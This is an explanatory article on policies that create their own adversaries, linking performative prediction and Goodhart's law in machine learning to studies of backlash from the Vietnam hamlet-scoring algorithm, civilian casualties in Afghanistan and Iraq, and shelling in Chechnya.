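# Training and evaluating AI policies whose actions create their own adversaries

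## How can a policy create its own adversaries?

In machine learning and decision theory, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Examples include a bank's rule for granting loans, an army's rule for choosing which villages to patrol, and a program that decides which posts a social network takes down. Engineers usually train and test a policy as if the world it acts on would stay the same whatever the policy did. This is close to true for a robot that sorts parcels, but people respond to how a policy treats them. Existing opponents learn to evade it, and people who had no quarrel with anyone may become opponents because of what it did to them. When an action meant to reduce opposition increases it instead, this is called backlash. Economists, computer scientists and researchers who study guerrilla war have each worked on part of the problem.

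### The assumption that the world holds still

The usual mathematical setting for training a policy is the Markov decision process. *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of MIT lecture notes, lists its five parts as states, actions, a transition model, a reward function and a discount factor. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where a patrol is and what it can see. The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the chosen action. "Markov" means that if the present state is known, nothing earlier helps to predict the next one.

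The policy receives a numerical reward after each action, and training aims to maximize the total over time. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. A reward k periods away is multiplied by γ to the power k, so a loss of 100 that arrives ten periods from now counts as about 35 if γ is 0.9, and as about 0.1 if γ is 0.5. Training with a low γ therefore puts almost no weight on losses that come late, as those from new opponents often do.

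In standard reinforcement learning, the transition model and the reward function are the same for every policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets both depend on which policy is deployed. For example, a self-driving car may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave, so that it meets different conditions from those its designers had in mind. The paper labels the value of a policy with both the policy that acts and the policy that shaped the environment. This notation can express how well a policy does in the environment it brings about, rather than in the one that supplied its training data.

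In a Markov decision process, actions can change the state, but the probability of each transition, given the state and action, is the same under every policy. If the state included every resident's attitude to the patrols, a rough search that turned a resident hostile would be an ordinary transition that satisfied this assumption. But the state almost always leaves attitudes out, because nobody can measure them. Two streets can then look identical in the data even though one has had a year of courteous patrols and the other a year of rough ones. The same action will have different results on each street, so the transition probabilities will seem to the designer to depend on the policy.

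The theory of supervised learning, in which a model learns to make predictions from labelled examples, also developed on the assumption that deploying a model does not change the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry about this assumption back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative forecast of the economy would change the economy. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced a map that assigns to each model the population that would result from deploying it. This map makes it possible to prove when repeated retraining converges, and to distinguish a model that is best for the population it has produced from one that does best once its own effect on the population is counted.

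### Four kinds of response

An imaginary customs post uses a policy to decide which lorries to stop and search for smuggled goods. The people on the road can respond in at least four ways.

| Response | What happens on the road | What the post's own figures show |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Smugglers hide goods where officers do not look | Fewer finds |
| Selection | Officers catch the clumsy smugglers and the skilful ones remain | Fewer finds |
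| Displacement | Smugglers move to a crossing fifty kilometres away | Fewer finds |
| Recruitment | Honest drivers who lost fresh cargo to long searches start to carry for smugglers | Little change, because the policy waves through drivers with clean records |

Adaptation, selection and displacement all lower the number of finds at the post, just as an end to smuggling would. A designer who rewards the policy for few finds will therefore count any of the three as success.

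Adaptation has the most developed theory. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game in which one player publishes a classifier and the other changes its features, at a cost, to get a favourable result. The theory lets a designer choose a rule that accounts for this gaming in advance. But the people in the model want only to be accepted throughout, and none of them comes to want the designer to fail.

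Selection matters because the number of opponents can fall much faster than their combined strength. Suppose ten smugglers work the road, five of whom bring in one load a month and five of whom bring in nine. If officers arrest the first five, the number of smugglers halves but the traffic falls by only a tenth. Computer security has the same pattern. According to *Metis AI* (Li, 2026), which summarises Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli's review of a decade of attacks on learning systems, each new defence selects for the attacks that get past it, and each patch redirects the attackers' effort without ending it. This redirection is displacement, which officers in the smuggling example could detect only by counting at the other crossings too.

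### Why recruitment is the hardest to see

The new opponents do not appear as opponents in earlier data. A smuggler who adapts was already smuggling last year, so last year's records contain examples of smuggling, though not of the latest method. The driver who turned to smuggling after the searches is correctly recorded there as honest, so a model trained on those records learns that such drivers are harmless. More data from the same period would not help, because the records are already accurate.

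The cause doesn't show up afterwards either. When officers finally catch this driver, they record an offence and have no reason to connect it with a spoiled cargo eight months earlier. The retrained model may then learn that such drivers are a risk and stop more of them, which spoils more cargo.

Designers often do not look for this effect. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many systems treat opponents' behaviour as noise or assume that there are no opponents. Manheim also describes a case in which a program forecasts more crime in a district, the police send more officers there, the officers find more crime, and the new figures seem to confirm the forecast. Recorded crime has risen, though perhaps no resident's behaviour has changed. So neither a rise in recorded opposition nor a flat record proves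 whether a policy has recruited new adversaries.

### How this differs from adversarial robustness

Most research on adversaries in machine learning is about adversarial robustness, or how strong an attack a model can withstand from an attacker who existed before the model did. One measure is how far someone can alter the pixels of an image before a classifier mislabels it. The usual training method finds, for each example, the worst change an attacker could make within a fixed limit, and fits the model to do well even then. The limit represents the attacker's strength, but the method doesn't account for how many attackers there are or why they attack. A model could therefore pass every such test even if it doubled the number of people who want to break it.

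Hardening a system might even create more adversaries. A fraud filter that is harder to fool may also freeze more honest customers' accounts, and some of those customers will look for ways around the filter.

Research on spam and fraud comes closer, since it lets the attack change. Li credits Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues with showing in 2004 that ordinary classifiers assume the data do not depend on the classifier, an assumption that fails as soon as spammers rewrite their messages to get through. But the spammers are there from the start, and only their tactics change. Mathematically, the distinction between changing adversaries' tactics and creating adversaries is not sharp. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, treats adversarial attacks as one more case of a population that shifts in response to a model. Recruitment could be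 put into the same framework by letting the share of attackers in the population depend on the model, but somebody would have to find out how it does.

### The stock of opponents

A simple piece of bookkeeping helps to keep the effects apart. Call the number of active opponents in period t the stock, Nₜ. Then

Nₜ₊₁ = Nₜ − Xₜ + Jₜ + Cₜ

where X is the number that the action removes, J is the number who would have joined the opposition anyway, and C is the number whom the action itself recruits. Without the action the next stock would have been Nₜ + Jₜ, so the effect of acting is C − X. There is backlash if C is larger than X. That is not the same as a rising stock, which needs only J + C to be larger than X. Opposition can grow under a policy that is working, if enough people were going to join regardless, and it can shrink under a policy that recruits heavily, if removals are heavier still.

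In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, popularized the argument that killing insurgents can create more of them. In a speech excerpted in *McChrystal Pushes COIN, COIN, COIN* (2009), he asked how many insurgents remain in an area if there are ten and a military operation kills two. His written guidance to the troops put the answer at twenty or more, rather than eight, because the dead have relatives who will want revenge, and said civilian deaths make the number higher. ISAF's *International Security Assistance Force Commander Issues Counterinsurgency Guidance* (2009) concluded that the war would be won through the support of the population, not by destroying the enemy.

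In the example, N = 10, X = 2 and the next stock is 20, so J + C = 12. If nobody would have joined anyway, each death produced six recruits. If twelve people would have joined anyway, the operation produced no recruits and left two fewer insurgents than there would otherwise have been. McChrystal's figures were an experienced commander's illustration, not a measurement. Measuring the effect would require separating J from C, which even a perfectly accurate count of insurgents can't do, because the total is 20 in both cases.

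Researchers have tried hardest to make that separation in studies of counterinsurgency, meaning military, police and political action against an armed movement that lives among civilians. They look for cases where something close to chance decided which places were hit, as with an algorithm's scores for hamlets in the Vietnam War, and compare those places with similar ones that were not.

X is usually the only term in the equation that an organisation records, and it will be too high if some of the people removed were never opponents. C can be negative, since a show of force may deter people who would otherwise have joined. Displacement looks like removal unless the count covers the places people move to, and selection does not appear unless N measures opponents' strength as well as their number.

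The stock of opponents also carries over from one period to the next, since recruits remain unless something removes them. An action that recruits slightly more people than it removes therefore does little harm once but a good deal of harm when repeated every week. The basic version of performative prediction doesn't include this carryover. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, it assumes the population reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Some extensions add a state that carries over, and modeling a growing stock of opponents requires one of them.

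### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such failures. In the adversarial one, another agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the failure. The paper includes the story, possibly untrue, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, in which people bred cobras to collect the money and the country ended up with more snakes than before.

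The people who bred cobras to collect the government's bounty were not its enemies, so the story is a looser example of a policy creating adversaries than it first appears. Manheim and Garrabrant's formal version is more useful. In it, the agent's goal after the bounty is its old goal plus the regulator's metric, so the policy has changed what the agent is trying to do. One could write recruitment the same way but subtract the metric, so that a person who used to be indifferent to it now gains when it falls.

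In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas used a similar observation to criticise the standard method of comparing economic policies. Economists estimated equations from past data and used them to forecast the effects of each policy. But the equations summarised decisions that people had made based on the policies they expected, so a new policy would change the equations themselves. Lucas gives the example of a temporary income tax surcharge. Households that know it will soon end keep up their spending, so the share of disposable income they spend jumps at once, and a forecast based on the old share is wrong.

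Lucas accepted that the same equations might forecast the next few quarters very well, but argued that this had no bearing on whether they could compare policies. Similarly, a model's accuracy in predicting next month's attacks under the present policy is no evidence that it can predict attacks under a harsher one. The critique fits adaptation better than recruitment, since the people in Lucas's examples change their decisions but not their preferences. It extends to recruitment if joining the opposition is treated as a decision that depends on the policy. Lucas proposed estimating how behaviour varies with the rule in force, and saw some hope of doing so from past data where rule changes had been openly discussed and understood. He expected the response to be unpredictable where a policy changed without explanation.

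## What happened when an algorithm helped choose which Vietnamese hamlets to bomb?

In the Vietnam War, the United States fought the Viet Cong, a guerrilla movement supported by communist North Vietnam, to keep a non-communist government in South Vietnam. Much of the American strategy depended on reaching what commanders called the crossover point, at which the Viet Cong would lose more people to death and defection than it recruited. At that point, X exceeds J + C in the stock equation.

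Supporters of heavy bombing expected it to raise X and make C negative, because people who saw the consequences of helping the insurgents would keep away from them. Sceptics replied that insurgents were hard to find, so bombs would often kill civilians instead, and C would be large and positive. If the sceptics were right, more bombing could push the crossover point further away.

President Lyndon Johnson saw a related difficulty. When General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, wanted more troops in April 1967, Johnson asked him, "When we add divisions, can't the enemy add divisions?" The exchange appears in *Crossover Points*, an online history of the war whose notes on sources, *Annex 2.15*, trace the question to the record of a meeting on 27 April. Even N was uncertain. Late that year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Westmoreland's headquarters lowered its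 official estimates of enemy strength in circumstances that are still disputed.

In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) estimated whether bombing near villages recruited more insurgents than it removed. They compared hamlets that were almost identical except for how a computer program had rounded their security scores. Comparing bombed hamlets with the rest would have been misleading, because pilots tended to bomb places where the insurgency was already strong.

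### How the program scored a hamlet

In 1967 American and South Vietnamese officials set up the Hamlet Evaluation System, in which American district advisers used their own judgement to grade each hamlet's security from A to E. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective score. For the new score, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some monthly and others quarterly, and a mainframe computer turned their answers into a grade.

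1. The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, called submodels. For each submodel it started by treating the five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), as equally likely.
2. It updated these probabilities with Bayes' rule, using a table of how likely each answer would be in a hamlet of each class. An answer more common in insecure hamlets shifted probability towards D and E.
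3. It counted an A as 5 points, a B as 4 and so on down to 1 for an E, worked out the expected number of points, and rounded the result to the nearest whole number.
4. It combined the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time, by fixed rules, until a single score from 1 to 5 remained.

Dell and Querubin give a simplified example with only two submodels, in which the algorithm rounds each submodel's score to the nearest whole number, averages the two, and rounds the average down. A hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.49 gets a 5 and a 4, which average 4.5, so its final score is 4, or B. If the second score were 0.01 higher, at 4.5, it would round to 5, and the hamlet's final score would be 5, or A.

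The position of the thresholds was fairly arbitrary. To fill in the probability tables, the designers surveyed officers in the field, inviting them to help design "a Bayesian processor". The officers' answers varied widely, so the designers dropped the most extreme and averaged the rest. The computer neither printed nor saved the unrounded scores, so nobody saw them. Dell and Querubin rebuilt them from uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington and the original answers about each hamlet, which were stored on old computer tapes.

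The program's overall grade for a hamlet was one of the considerations in choosing targets, along with the goals for the region, the position and safety of friendly troops, and enemy movements. Regional commanders planned most strikes in advance to fill a quota, and more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not made in response to current intelligence.

### Comparing hamlets on either side of a threshold

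If the thresholds were arbitrary, hamlets just below and just above them should have been alike on average, except for the grade that planners saw. Falling just below a threshold could then serve as what economists call an instrument, something that changes the treatment (here bombing) and affects the outcome only through that treatment. The sample contains about 12,200 hamlets, each observed when it first came close to a threshold.

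The grade affected the bombing. In the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery fire near a hamlet's inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above, against an average of 28%. From then until the American withdrawal in January 1973, the gap averaged 4.4 points, against an average of 26%. The records combine air and artillery fire, but the grade had no immediate effect on where ground troops operated, so Dell and Querubin attribute the gap mainly to air strikes.

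The 1969 pilot is a good check on this, because the computer produced scores that year but officials did not circulate them to planners. Hamlets just below a threshold received no more fire afterwards than those just above. If something about the hamlets themselves had caused the extra bombing, the gap should have appeared in 1969 too.

Dell and Querubin also checked whether hamlets just above and just below a threshold differed before the scoring. Bombing in the previous quarter was almost equal in the two groups, and so were Viet Cong attacks in every year from 1964 to 1969. Of about forty characteristics in the previous quarter, two differed at the usual 5% significance level, roughly what chance alone would produce. Hamlets just below a threshold were somewhat less likely to have manufactured goods or non-rice food available.

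Dell and Querubin also checked whether the grade could have affected hamlets through something other than bombing. They found no immediate change in American or South Vietnamese ground operations, naval attacks, local militias or development teams. The only other programme they could find that used the hamlet grades directly, a campaign to drive the Viet Cong out of D and E hamlets, ended before their sample began.

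Bombing jumped at the thresholds between A and B, B and C, and D and E, but not at the one between C and D, where planes or artillery hit hamlets on both sides of the threshold in about half of all months. Security later worsened mainly at the three thresholds where bombing had jumped, which supports the design, though the estimates for individual thresholds are imprecise.

### The effects of bombing

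The table gives the estimated effect of going from no strikes to the average amount of bombing over the rest of the war. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Sample average | Change, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village has an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
| Viet Cong political branch is active | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
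| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Local government systematically collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| Residents have access to a primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |
| Households take part in non-communist civic organisations | 29% | −13 | −27 to 0 |

These numbers are scaled up from a much smaller difference. Hamlets just below a threshold were only about 4.5 percentage points more likely to have a guerrilla squad than those just above it, and their bombing was only 4.4 points higher. The calculation divides the first gap by the second, then multiplies by 26, the difference in points between no bombing and the average. This assumes that each extra month of strikes does about the same harm, and the scaling magnifies any error in the small gaps.

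Such a calculation is more trustworthy when the instrument strongly predicts the treatment. The F statistic measures this strength, and by an old rule of thumb it should exceed 10. Here it is 14.9 for bombing in the next quarter, 11.5 for bombing over the rest of the war, and close to 10 for several outcomes in the table. In *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science* (2023), Lal, Lockhart and colleagues reanalyzed 70 designs from 67 published articles. Using stricter methods, they could not rule out an effect of zero in 17 to 35% of the designs, compared with 10% using the originally reported standard errors. The intervals in the table may therefore be too narrow.

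The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Dell and Querubin randomly shuffled the hamlets' distances from the threshold 1,000 times to see how often chance would produce gaps in the outcomes as large as the real ones. The results were similar to those of the standard tests. This check does not divide by the small gap in bombing, so a weak instrument can't distort it. A simple regression without the instrument gave estimates similar to the instrumental ones. Lal and colleagues regard it as a warning sign when the instrumental estimate is much larger than the simple one, and it was at least five times as large in a third of the designs they examined.

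Since hamlets on the two sides of a threshold were alike beforehand, about as many people in each should have joined the Viet Cong without the strikes. J therefore cancels out of the comparison, leaving C − X, the net effect of the strikes. This was positive, so the bombing produced backlash. The records show whether a squad was active but not how many fighters it had, so we can't calculate recruits per strike to compare with McChrystal's figure.

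The ratings came from American advisers, who might have exaggerated Viet Cong activity to justify the strikes or hidden it to make them look successful, so Dell and Querubin checked other sources. In surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, residents of hamlets just below a threshold reported more Viet Cong terrorism and rated the police as less effective. Military records show that American troops later fought more often near bombed hamlets, as one would expect if security there had worsened. The records also show more Viet Cong deaths. These body counts were unreliable and often included civilians, but an officer judged by them would have seen progress in the places where the insurgency was growing.

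### New recruits, or fighters from elsewhere?

The guerrilla squads are the best evidence that the increase did not come from insurgents moving to bombed hamlets from quieter places. Their members were part-time fighters from the village itself, unlike the main-force units, which moved around the country. Bombing also seems to have raised the share of households taking part in the Viet Cong's political work by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 3%, although this estimate is not quite significant at the 5% level.

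Dell and Querubin also looked for effects on neighbouring places, within ten kilometres and within the same Viet Cong administrative district. If fighters had merely moved from these places into the bombed hamlets, the neighbours should have become safer. They found few effects there, and most of those were in the same direction as in the bombed hamlets. This is also evidence against deterrence by example, the idea that people who see a nearby village destroyed will turn against the insurgents.

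Still, the study measures the effect of bombing one hamlet rather than another, so it can't give the total effect of the air war on recruitment. If news of the bombing angered or frightened people throughout South Vietnam, the effect would be equal on the two sides of each threshold and would not show up in the comparison.

The results are also limited to places that planners bombed because of a slightly worse grade, often knowing little about who was there. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever its grade, so those strikes do not influence the estimates.

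Dell and Querubin think people joined the fight more out of grievance than poverty. They quote a soldier who decided to go south and fight immediately after an American bomb killed his fiancée. In RAND Corporation interviews with 2,400 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, volunteers reported grievances against the government more often than men the Viet Cong had drafted by force. But the volunteers had also been poorer, and bombing may have given men less to lose by leaving their farms to fight. In the hamlet data, bombing had weaker and slower effects on the economy than on security, but the data are too noisy to rule this explanation out.

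### How the bombing fed back into the score

A hamlet that narrowly missed an A was more likely to come under fire, which increased insurgent activity and made the hamlet less secure. Advisers recorded the change in the next quarter's answers, the program produced a lower score, and planners became more likely to bomb the hamlet again. Rounding a hamlet's score once could therefore keep affecting how it was bombed until the Americans left.

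More careful record-keeping would not have broken this loop, because the lower score was correct. The hamlet really had become more dangerous, unlike a district where police merely record more crime. A planner checking the records would have seen that hamlets with slightly worse grades later became more dangerous, and might have concluded that the grades predicted danger well. The planner would have had to compare these hamlets with similar ones that had not been bombed, as Dell and Querubin did more than forty years later, to see that the strikes had caused some of that danger.

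The loop seems to have sustained the gap without widening it, since the gap averaged 4.4 points until withdrawal, slightly less than the 5.4 points of the first quarter.

### The Army and the Marines

Dell and Querubin also compare two ways of fighting. The US Marine Corps commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions, and the US Army commanded the one next to it. The Marines placed small units in villages to work with local security forces, built schools and provided medical care. The Army relied on heavy firepower and large raids to find and destroy the enemy. The military historian Austin Long found that after the Army took over some districts from the Marines in 1967, fighting there produced refugees five times as fast.

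Dell and Querubin compared 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary. On the Marine side, an armed Viet Cong presence was 56 percentage points less likely and Viet Cong attacks on hamlets were 48 points less likely. But the Viet Cong's political branch was equally active on both sides, and a combined measure of security was only about 10 points better on the Marine side, a difference that could be due to chance. In opinion surveys, people in the Marine region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans and 39 points more likely to report no hostility towards the United States in their community. These surveys covered only 13 hamlets near the boundary, so to compare attitudes, Dell and Querubin had to include places up to 100 kilometres away.

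This evidence is weaker than the evidence from rounding. The boundary followed existing provincial borders, and everything that differed between the two services changed there at once. Marine officers could spend a whole year in combat posts, for example, while Army officers changed posts after six months. Hamlets on the Marine side also had more roads in 1929, according to French colonial maps. But Viet Cong attacks before the Marines arrived were similar on the two sides, and so were soldiers' scores on the armed forces' aptitude test. Dell and Querubin conclude that the difference in strategy probably mattered, but can't tell which part of the Marines' approach was responsible.

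Both regions were also at war and had American troops in them, so the comparison can suggest that restraint did less harm than heavy firepower, but it provides no evidence on whether restraint was better than not intervening at all.

### An earlier study with a weaker instrument

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas had already concluded in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011) that bombing helped the Viet Cong. They studied more than 10,000 hamlets from July to December 1969, during the pilot, when the rounded scores did not yet influence the bombing. They measured control of each hamlet with one index from the same evaluation system, on a scale from 1 (full government control) to 5 (full insurgent control). They counted a hamlet as bombed if a strike fell within two kilometres of its centre.

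Among hamlets under full insurgent control in July, 74% of those bombed in September were still under full insurgent control in December, compared with 51% of those not bombed that month. But pilots bombed hamlets under full insurgent control about ten times as often as those under full government control, and they may have picked the ones where the Viet Cong was most firmly established. Kocher and colleagues tried to correct for this selection by using insurgent control in July and August as instruments for bombing in September, while holding control in September constant. This works only if no unmeasured trait of a hamlet affected control in July, August and December without also showing up in its September rating.

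Dell and Querubin object that an instrument must be unrelated to the insurgents' initial strength, whereas this one measures it. The objection seems right. A five-point rating is crude, so two hamlets with the same rating in September could differ a good deal in how well the Viet Cong had organised them. The one with the stronger organisation would probably have had higher ratings in the summer, and again in December even without any bombing.

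The size of the estimates also suggests that something is wrong. In one version, bombing a hamlet moves it more than nine points towards insurgent control, on a scale where the largest possible move is four. The instruments in that version easily pass the usual test of strength, with an F of 57, but F doesn't measure whether an instrument affects the outcome other than through bombing. Kocher and colleagues also tested whether the two instruments give consistent estimates, and they do, but instruments that share a flaw can give consistent estimates that are both wrong.

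Kocher and colleagues also matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar populations, terrain, wealth and prior control, which gave more believable results than their other method. Bombing made a hamlet under moderate government control in July about 10 percentage points less likely to still be under moderate control in December. Matching can't adjust for unmeasured factors, and Kocher and colleagues worried most about the activity of ground troops. Their findings agree in direction with Dell and Querubin's but would be much less convincing on their own.

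Kocher and colleagues also had good reason to study control instead of counting attacks. A hamlet can be quiet because the government holds it securely, or because the Viet Cong does and has nobody left there to fight. They suggest this may partly explain why their conclusion differs from a study of Russian shelling in Chechnya, which counted attacks and found that they fell.

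## Does force create more opponents than it removes in other wars?

American bombing strengthened the Viet Cong in the hamlets it hit, but the results of studies of later wars conflict. Insurgent attacks increased after foreign troops killed civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq, apparently for different reasons in each country, but decreased after Russian artillery shelled villages in Chechnya. Researchers disagree about whether American drone strikes in Pakistan increased or reduced militant attacks.

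Almost all of these studies count attacks, because nobody keeps reliable records of who joins an insurgency. The number of attacks in a period is aN, where N is the number of opponents and a is the average number of attacks each carries out. Recruitment raises N, but a can change while N stays the same, for example if fighters run short of explosives or troops stop hearing where the fighters are hiding. To find out whether force creates opponents, researchers have to work out which of the two changed.

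### Using timing to identify recruitment

*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) sets out four ways killing civilians could affect later attacks.

| Mechanism | What happens after troops kill civilians | Expected change in attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Revenge | Relatives, friends and neighbours of the victims join the insurgents | A rise near the killings that builds over months |
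| Propaganda | People who only heard about the deaths join | A slow rise, including in other districts |
| Information | Residents stop telling troops about insurgents and their weapons | A quick rise that soon fades |
| Capacity | The operation that killed the civilians also killed insurgent leaders or destroyed supplies | A quick fall that lasts until the insurgents replace them |

Revenge and propaganda both increase N, so both count as recruitment. They should work slowly, because insurgents need time to train new people and fit them into units. Information and capacity mainly affect a, and can do so within days. A loss of information also raises N later, because troops who receive fewer tips capture fewer insurgents. In the stock equation, X falls while C stays the same, so opposition grows even though the killings have recruited nobody.

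Condra and colleagues defined the short run as two weeks or less and the long run as two to three months. They checked whether deaths in one district led to attacks in neighboring districts, to separate the effects of revenge from those of propaganda.

Troops kill more civilians where there is more fighting, and fighting tends to continue in the same places, so a correlation between civilian deaths and later attacks would be weak evidence that the deaths caused the attacks. Condra and colleagues relied on the fact that the amount of fighting in a district is fairly predictable, but whether a stray round hits a civilian depends on luck. In Afghanistan, the district, the month and the recent level of violence together accounted for 63% of the variation in attacks, but only 3% of the variation in civilian casualties caused by ISAF, the NATO-led force.

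### A slow rise in Afghanistan and a quick one in Iraq

The Afghan data run from January 2009 to March 2010 and include 4,077 civilian casualties and almost 25,000 combat incidents, grouped by district into two-week periods. Condra and colleagues matched periods in districts with similar ethnic make-up and recent history of attacks, then compared those in which ISAF harmed more civilians with those in which it harmed fewer. More harm led to more attacks. The effect was not significant in the short run, whether the victims were men or women and children, and was largest about 14 weeks later. The rise came almost entirely from districts of the Pashtuns, the ethnic group that dominates the Taliban, and there was little sign of it in neighbouring districts.

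One would expect this pattern from revenge, and Condra and colleagues cite research on the Pashtun social code, which requires a man to avenge a dishonour. But they had no data on recruits. A slow, local rise could also come from insurgent commanders sending more of their existing fighters to a district where people had become more willing to shelter them.

The size of the effect is unclear. For a typical incident, in which ISAF killed or wounded two civilians, the abstract reports one additional attack over the next six weeks, while the introduction reports six additional attacks. The results section reports 0.03 attacks per casualty, which would be 0.06 for a typical incident. In separate regressions, roadside bombings rose in the two months after ISAF harmed civilians, but total attacks did not. Condra and colleagues trust the bombing result more because insurgents initiate nearly all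 bombings, while a firefight may begin with an ISAF raid. That is a good reason, but the result would be stronger if total attacks had also risen.

When they repeated the analysis for Iraq, from February 2004 to December 2008, they found no lasting rise in attacks. But two of them, Condra and Shapiro, found a brief rise when they looked at individual weeks. *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012) covers all 104 Iraqi districts over five years. Attacks increased in the week after the American-led Coalition killed civilians and stayed higher for two to five weeks. When insurgents killed civilians while attacking soldiers, attacks decreased slightly the following week.

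For a typical Coalition incident, with two deaths, Condra and Shapiro estimate 0.9 extra attacks the next week in an average district. This figure comes from matching districts with similar histories of violence. Their main regression also gives a positive effect, but one about sixty times smaller, which works out at roughly 0.015 attacks. The effect of insurgent killings is about the same size under both methods, but it isn't statistically significant when they use matching. A typical insurgent incident would mean about 0.4 fewer attacks in a mid-sized district with a mixed population. (The article gives 3.6, which looks like a slipped decimal point.)

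Condra and Shapiro think the information mechanism explains both results. The effects came from urban districts, where more people can see what insurgents are doing and insurgents find it harder to work out who informed on them. The type of attack also matters, because any neighbour with a telephone can report someone planting a roadside bomb or preparing an ambush, while a rocket crew several kilometres from its target is much safer. Bombings and direct-fire attacks increased after Coalition killings, while rocket and mortar attacks fell.

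But this design could hardly have detected recruitment. Condra and Shapiro note that a recruit may take from days to months to carry out a first attack, and that insurgent groups move their fighters around. Someone who joined because of a death in one district in March might plant a bomb in another district in June, and the weekly data would show no connection.

Condra and colleagues suggest that civilian deaths led to revenge in Afghanistan and silence in Iraq because insurgents in the two countries were short of different things. Iraq had many more foreign troops relative to its population, so a unit was usually close enough to act on a tip, and insurgents depended on their neighbours' silence. In rural Afghanistan troops were spread thinly, and an extra fighter made more difference. This explanation is plausible, but two wars are too few to test it. The casualty figures also came from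 different sources, military reports in Afghanistan and mostly the press in Iraq.

### Tips from civilians

*Who Takes the Blame?* inferred the fall in information from the pattern of attacks, because the records of tips were secret. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) used newly declassified counts of tips for 13 Iraqi provinces over 60 weeks from June 2007. Each civilian casualty caused by the Coalition led to about 0.8 fewer tips in that province the next week, and each one caused by insurgents led to about 0.5 more. Insurgents killed four civilians in a typical week in which they killed any, which would have brought the Coalition two more tips, or about a tenth of the weekly average.

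The effects are modest, but one tip could lead to a raid that captured a prominent insurgent or a large store of weapons. The insurgents evidently thought tips mattered. According to American documents that Shaver and Shapiro obtained, the tip lines received more than 5,000 calls a day, three quarters of which were harassment or death threats.

The larger response to Coalition killings may be due to chance, since the difference between the two effects isn't significant in the main analysis. But we might also expect a larger response because the Coalition was easier and safer to punish. Iraqis angry with it could do nothing, as most Iraqis did anyway, while those angry with the insurgents had to phone in a tip and risk torture and death if the insurgents found out.

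Wright, Condra and colleagues (2025), in *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations*, studied whether tips helped troops in Afghanistan act against insurgents, using military records of about 97,000 pieces of intelligence, most of them from local contacts. Tips increased after insurgent attacks that harmed civilians, and troops then found more bombs, raided more safe houses and detained more suspects. Troops found and cleared roughly one more bomb for every twelve tips about roadside bombs.

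These results complicate the contrast between the two wars, because Condra and colleagues had found no sign of the information mechanism in Afghanistan. The earlier study may have missed the effects because they are small and it covered only fifteen months, while the later study covered nine years. Wright and colleagues could not obtain the records of harm caused by foreign or government forces, so they couldn't test whether Afghans also withheld information after ISAF killed civilians.

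### Shelling in Chechnya

Researchers distinguish between selective violence, which targets particular people for something the attackers believe they did, and indiscriminate violence, which hits people regardless of what they did. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued that indiscriminate violence usually fails because it gives people no reason to obey. If a villager who helps the government is as likely to die as one who helps the rebels, staying away from the rebels offers no protection, and joining them may offer some.

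Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, reached the opposite conclusion about Chechnya, a region in southern Russia where separatists were fighting the Russian army. He matched villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages it had not shelled. He then compared the change in insurgent attacks over the 90 days after each strike. Attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. Deadlier or more destructive shelling did not lead to more attacks either, as it should have if grievance was driving people to fight.

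The argument depends on how the Russians chose where and when to fire. Under "harassment and interdiction", gunners fired barrages of varying length at irregular times, without evidence that the enemy was there. In an earlier working paper, also titled *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall called the strikes random and the study a natural experiment. If the fire was random, shelled and unshelled villages would have been alike on average, and matching would only make the comparison more precise. If officers favoured some villages, perhaps because of rumours or because they were easy to reach from a base, the result depends on whether the matching captured everything that influenced their choices.

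Souleimanov and Siroky questioned whether the fall in attacks shows that shelling worked, arguing that people seeking revenge may have waited longer or struck somewhere else (cited in Schwab, Krause and Massoud, 2023, *The bombing of hospitals and local violence dynamics in civil wars*). The rise in Afghanistan was largest after about 98 days, so a 90-day window could miss much of a similar effect.

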